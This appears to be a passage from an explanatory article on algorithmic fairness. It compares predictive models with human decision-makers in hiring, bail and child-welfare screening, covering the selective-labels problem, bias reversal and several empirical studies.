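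Carrasco thinks the opposing gaps explain why earlier studies of gender bias in language models disagreed, and he recommends auditing each occupation separately. The pymetrics hiring records described earlier hid gaps between positions in a similar way. Instructing the models to be neutral changed little, and instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by over 20%, many times the original gap. Adding detail about education and experience reduced some differences in what the models wrote, but did not remove every difference in how they judged it.

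Carrasco describes the models as a mirror of the labour market, which would make this an inherited bias. That is probably right about the direction of the gaps, but a shortage of women in an occupation doesn't show that employers there reject women with the same qualifications as men. Fewer women may train for the work or apply. If employers treated equal applicants equally, a model that marked women down would be treating the shortage of women in a job as evidence that they are less good at it. The association would be in its training data, but the model would have introduced the unequal treatment. The experiments used English prompts and the US labour market and did not follow real applicants, so they can't show how the models compare with human recruiters.

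## Models compared with the people whose decisions trained them

A hiring model that marks women down may be fairer or less fair than the recruiters it would replace. Comparing them properly means checking both sets of decisions against how the applicants would have performed. But nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed, whether refused borrowers would have repaid, or whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it makes a model hard to judge when it disagrees with the people whose decisions produced its training data.

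### Estimating the missing outcomes

Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that every judge sees similar people. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, have a model choose ten of them to jail, and compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the 80 whom the strict judge released. They can observe the outcomes for both groups because the judges released everyone in them. But the comparison can't show whether the model would be right to release someone the lenient judge jailed.

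Differences between judges also help to estimate how risky a whole group is. If judges who release 60%, 70% and 80% of a group see misconduct among 24%, 27% and 30% of the people they release, extending a straight line through those points gives 36% for a judge who releases everyone.

A more cautious method is to calculate bounds. If a judge releases 90% of a group and 30% of those released misbehave, the rate for the whole group must be between 27%, if none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, and 37%, if all of them would have. In a study of New York City judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan used bounds to estimate that "at least 20%" of them make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

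Employers can run an experiment in which they interview some applicants whom recruiters would have rejected. Researchers can also follow rejected applicants into other jobs. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, did this and found that an AI assessment of interviews predicted applicants' later employment substantially better than human recruiters did.

### When prejudice makes a model more favourable

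Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that missing outcomes can make a model favour the group that earlier decision-makers treated worse. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, all with the same qualifications on paper. In each group, managers can tell from the interview that 40 applicants have an 80% chance of succeeding, 40 have a 60% chance and 20 have a 30% chance. The managers hire anyone from group A with at least a 50% chance but require at least 70% from group B. They therefore hire 80 people from group A, of whom 56 succeed, and 40 from group B, of whom 32 succeed.

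The firm then trains a model on the paper qualifications and group membership, but not on the managers' interview impressions. The model's predictions depend on the label it is trained to predict.

| Label | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, using only the people hired | 70% | 80% |
| Hired | 80% | 40% |
| Hired and succeeded, counting everyone else as a failure | 56% | 32% |
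| True chance of success | 62% | 62% |

With the first label, the model favours group B, because the managers hired only its best applicants. If the firm hires everyone with a predicted chance of at least 75%, it will hire all of group B and none of group A. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the managers' bias, and Rambachan and Roth call it "bias reversal". With the second and third labels, the model inherits the managers' prejudice.

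The same reasoning applies to police searches, except that prejudice there produces more records of a group instead of fewer. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, they will find contraband on its members less often, so a model trained on the results will rate that group as less risky. This resembles one possible explanation for the first Amsterdam model, which was biased against the group that caseworkers had apparently favoured.

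Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on over 350,000 searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, and discarded some of the searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population, while a model trained to predict whether someone would be searched placed more of them there. Because the prejudice was simulated, the test doesn't show how much real prejudice the original records contained.

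Bias reversal depends on several assumptions:

- The decision-makers have useful information that the records lack. If the managers had only the paper qualifications, people hired from either group with the same qualifications would do equally well, and the model would have no reason to prefer group B.
- The outcome is measured fairly. If supervisors failed to record one in eight of group B's successes, its recorded rate would fall from 80% to 70%, the same as group A's.
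- Prejudice works like a higher standard. Managers who judged group B less accurately might hire a worse selection from it.
- The model can identify the group, directly or through proxies. Otherwise the effect can go either way.

The theorem also compares a model trained on more prejudiced decisions with one trained on less prejudiced decisions. It doesn't compare either model with the people who made those decisions, so a model could inherit some of their prejudice and still be fairer than they were.

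### Two studies of résumé screening

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) worked out when this happens with the third label in the table. In his theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. Type 1 candidates are better, but the recruiter is prejudiced against them and picks them only on occasional whims. Suppose type 1 candidates pass 60% of interviews and type 0 candidates pass 30%.

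| Recruiter picks type 1 | Recorded successes, type 1 | Recorded successes, type 0 | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 40% × 60% = 24% | 60% × 30% = 18% | Type 1 every time |
| 20% of the time | 20% × 60% = 12% | 80% × 30% = 24% | Type 0 every time |

The recruiter's inconsistency works like a small experiment. If it produces enough interviews with type 1 candidates, the model learns that they are better. Otherwise, the model is worse than the recruiter, who sometimes made the right choice. The break-even point here is one third.

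The theory is less encouraging when the two groups are equally good. If both types passed 60% of interviews and the recruiter picked type 1 in 40% of cases, the recorded success rates would be 24% for type 1 and 36% for type 2. The model would then never pick type 1, so the recruiter's moderate prejudice would become complete exclusion.

Cowgill then ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on past applications to predict who would receive a job offer, labeling people who never got an interview as failures. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these and left the rest to its usual recruiters, who interviewed about half of them. Interviewers didn't know whether the model or a recruiter had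 chosen each candidate.

The extra candidates, whom the model approved and recruiters would have rejected, passed 37% of their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates approved by both the model and the recruiters. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and they wrote more code once hired. Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and people without elite degrees or referrals, but the 2020 draft doesn't discuss how much each group gained. The experiment produced no evidence about the candidates whom both the model and the recruiters rejected.

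*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2021) examined professional-services hiring at a Fortune 500 firm. Conventional models trained on past interviews would have chosen applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, but far fewer of them would have been Black or Hispanic, because such models favour groups with proven track records. A model that gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was uncertain improved on the recruiters' choices and selected a more diverse group.

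The label alone can't explain why the two studies differ. Cowgill's model helped groups that recruiters had overlooked, even though it used the kind of label that passes on prejudice. The conventional models that Li and colleagues tested learned from the results of people who had been interviewed, which can produce bias reversal, but they reduced diversity. According to Cowgill, recruiters had been inconsistent enough about unusual candidates to leave useful records of them. The firm that Li and colleagues studied may have had too few such records, or the models' features may have been less informative about Black and Hispanic applicants.

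### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence that a model can improve on human decisions comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model to predict who would miss a court date, using data on New York defendants whom judges had released. In simulations, using the model's predictions to decide whom to jail could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. They estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released from the outcomes of similar people who had been released, and checked this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, as described above.

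Without a fairness constraint, Black defendants would have made up about 60% of the people jailed under the model, compared with 57% under the judges and 49% of all defendants. When Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates for every race, missed court dates still fell by about 23%. The model was accurate enough for the city to reduce both the racial gap and missed court dates, but only if someone chose to add a fairness constraint.

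Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, reached a more critical conclusion about a similar model in the same city. They used 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges who were assigned more or less at random. Misconduct in their study meant missing a court date or being arrested again. They wanted to know whether the model would treat white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct equally:

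Δ = (gap in release rates among people who would not misbehave) × (1 − m) + (gap among people who would) × m

Here m is the share of all defendants who would misbehave if released. Arnold and colleagues estimated it by extending the pattern across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, as in the earlier example. Their estimates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. They used the same method to estimate the share of defendants who would misbehave and whom the model would release.

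When the model was set to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released, Δ was about 8 percentage points in favour of white defendants. The model excluded race, so the difference must come through proxies for it. The published estimates imply the following rates.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, among people who would not misbehave | 85% | 83% |
| Released, among people who would misbehave | 65% | 49% |
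| Would misbehave, among people the model would release | 29% | 31% |
| Would misbehave, among people the model would jail | 55% | 70% |

Most of the 8-point gap therefore arises because the model is more likely to release white defendants who would go on to misbehave than Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not misbehave, the gap is small, and Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero at this release rate. The last two rows point the other way, since the Black defendants the model would jail are riskier than the white ones. The impossibility results predict such conflicts when base rates differ. Unequal policing could account for some of the difference in base rates, because misconduct includes new arrests.

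The judges seem to have been somewhat fairer than this model. They released 76.7% of white and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 points, compared with 10.4 points for the model. In a companion study, Arnold and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the judges' gap, or a little under 5 points, to unequal treatment of people with equal potential for misconduct. The missing outcomes made surprisingly little difference to Δ, which was 1.2 points lower when calculated using only the people whom judges had released.

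### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Both bail studies examine what would happen if a model decided alone, but most institutions give the model's score to a person. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool predicts events such as a child's removal into foster care.

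In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported that the score alone would have produced a wider racial gap than the workers who used it did. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives that paper's figures for the share of children whose cases would lead to an investigation.

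| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, investigating high risks | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, investigating only the highest band | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues emphasise the comparison in the third row. It isn't quite fair to the tool, because following the score would mean investigating many more children than the workers did, and a different cut-off can change the gap. But the last row, calculated from the paper's count of children in each risk band, shows a wider gap than the workers' even when following the score would mean investigating far fewer children. The choice of cut-off therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

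It is harder to say whether the score or the workers were more accurate. The original analysis put the score's accuracy at 51.0% and the workers' at 46.5%, but the corrected data put them at 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not settle the question. A decision to investigate can affect whether a child enters foster care, and the workers were not trying to predict the same events as the tool. The analysis also used scores recalculated to correct a glitch, which were not always the scores the workers had seen.

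*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that the same tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate, open a case and remove a child from home. The researchers compared how the gap changed after the tool was introduced with how they would have expected it to change without the tool. Two of the three had helped to develop the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues published a revised version of the study in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2026.

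The two findings are compatible because they have different baselines. Workers who see the score can be fairer than both workers without it and the score alone. A county deciding whether to give its staff a score needs the first comparison, while one considering full automation needs the second.

### How people use a score

Newer experiments confirm that a model can improve human decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which showing child-protection workers a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. This may be because workers began to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. In a hiring experiment by Mallory Avery and colleagues, evaluators without AI scores rated women lower than men, and providing the scores closed the gap.

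But people may also follow a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one race. Participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) presents this result as evidence that human review is a weak safeguard. At the company Cowgill studied, recruiters agreed with 60% of the model's choices when they judged independently and 85% when they knew what it had chosen.

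The workers in Allegheny County may have resisted the score more than participants in the résumé experiment resisted the AI because the workers knew details of each report that the tool did not use, which gave them more reason to think they knew better. Incentives also affect whether people follow recommendations. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases, possibly because a judge who followed one would get less blame if the defendant later committed a crime. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

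### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Label | Baseline | Who decides | Effect on the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Missed court dates | Judges | Model | Better, but only with a fairness constraint |
| Arnold and colleagues | Missed court dates or new arrests | Equal treatment of equal risks | Model | Worse |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Events such as removal into foster care | Workers with the score | Model | Worse |
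| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Same as above | Workers without the score | Workers with the score | Better |
| Cowgill | Job offers, counting people not interviewed as failures | Recruiters | Model, for some applicants | Better |
| Li and colleagues | Hiring after an interview | Recruiters | Conventional model | Worse |

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement, especially in Allegheny County. It also explains part of the contrast between the bail studies, because a model can fall short of equal treatment and still help a city improve on its judges' decisions. The rest of that contrast comes from the fairness constraint. Without it, both bail models would have widened the judges' racial gap.

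The label matters most when it records somebody's decision. Investigators and courts decide on foster care placement, so a score that predicts placement can carry their prejudices into a hotline worker's first decision. A missed court date is closer to a plain fact, although it can also depend on things like transport or time off work. The résumé studies show that a model needs both a good label and enough records of the people whom earlier decision-makers tended to reject.
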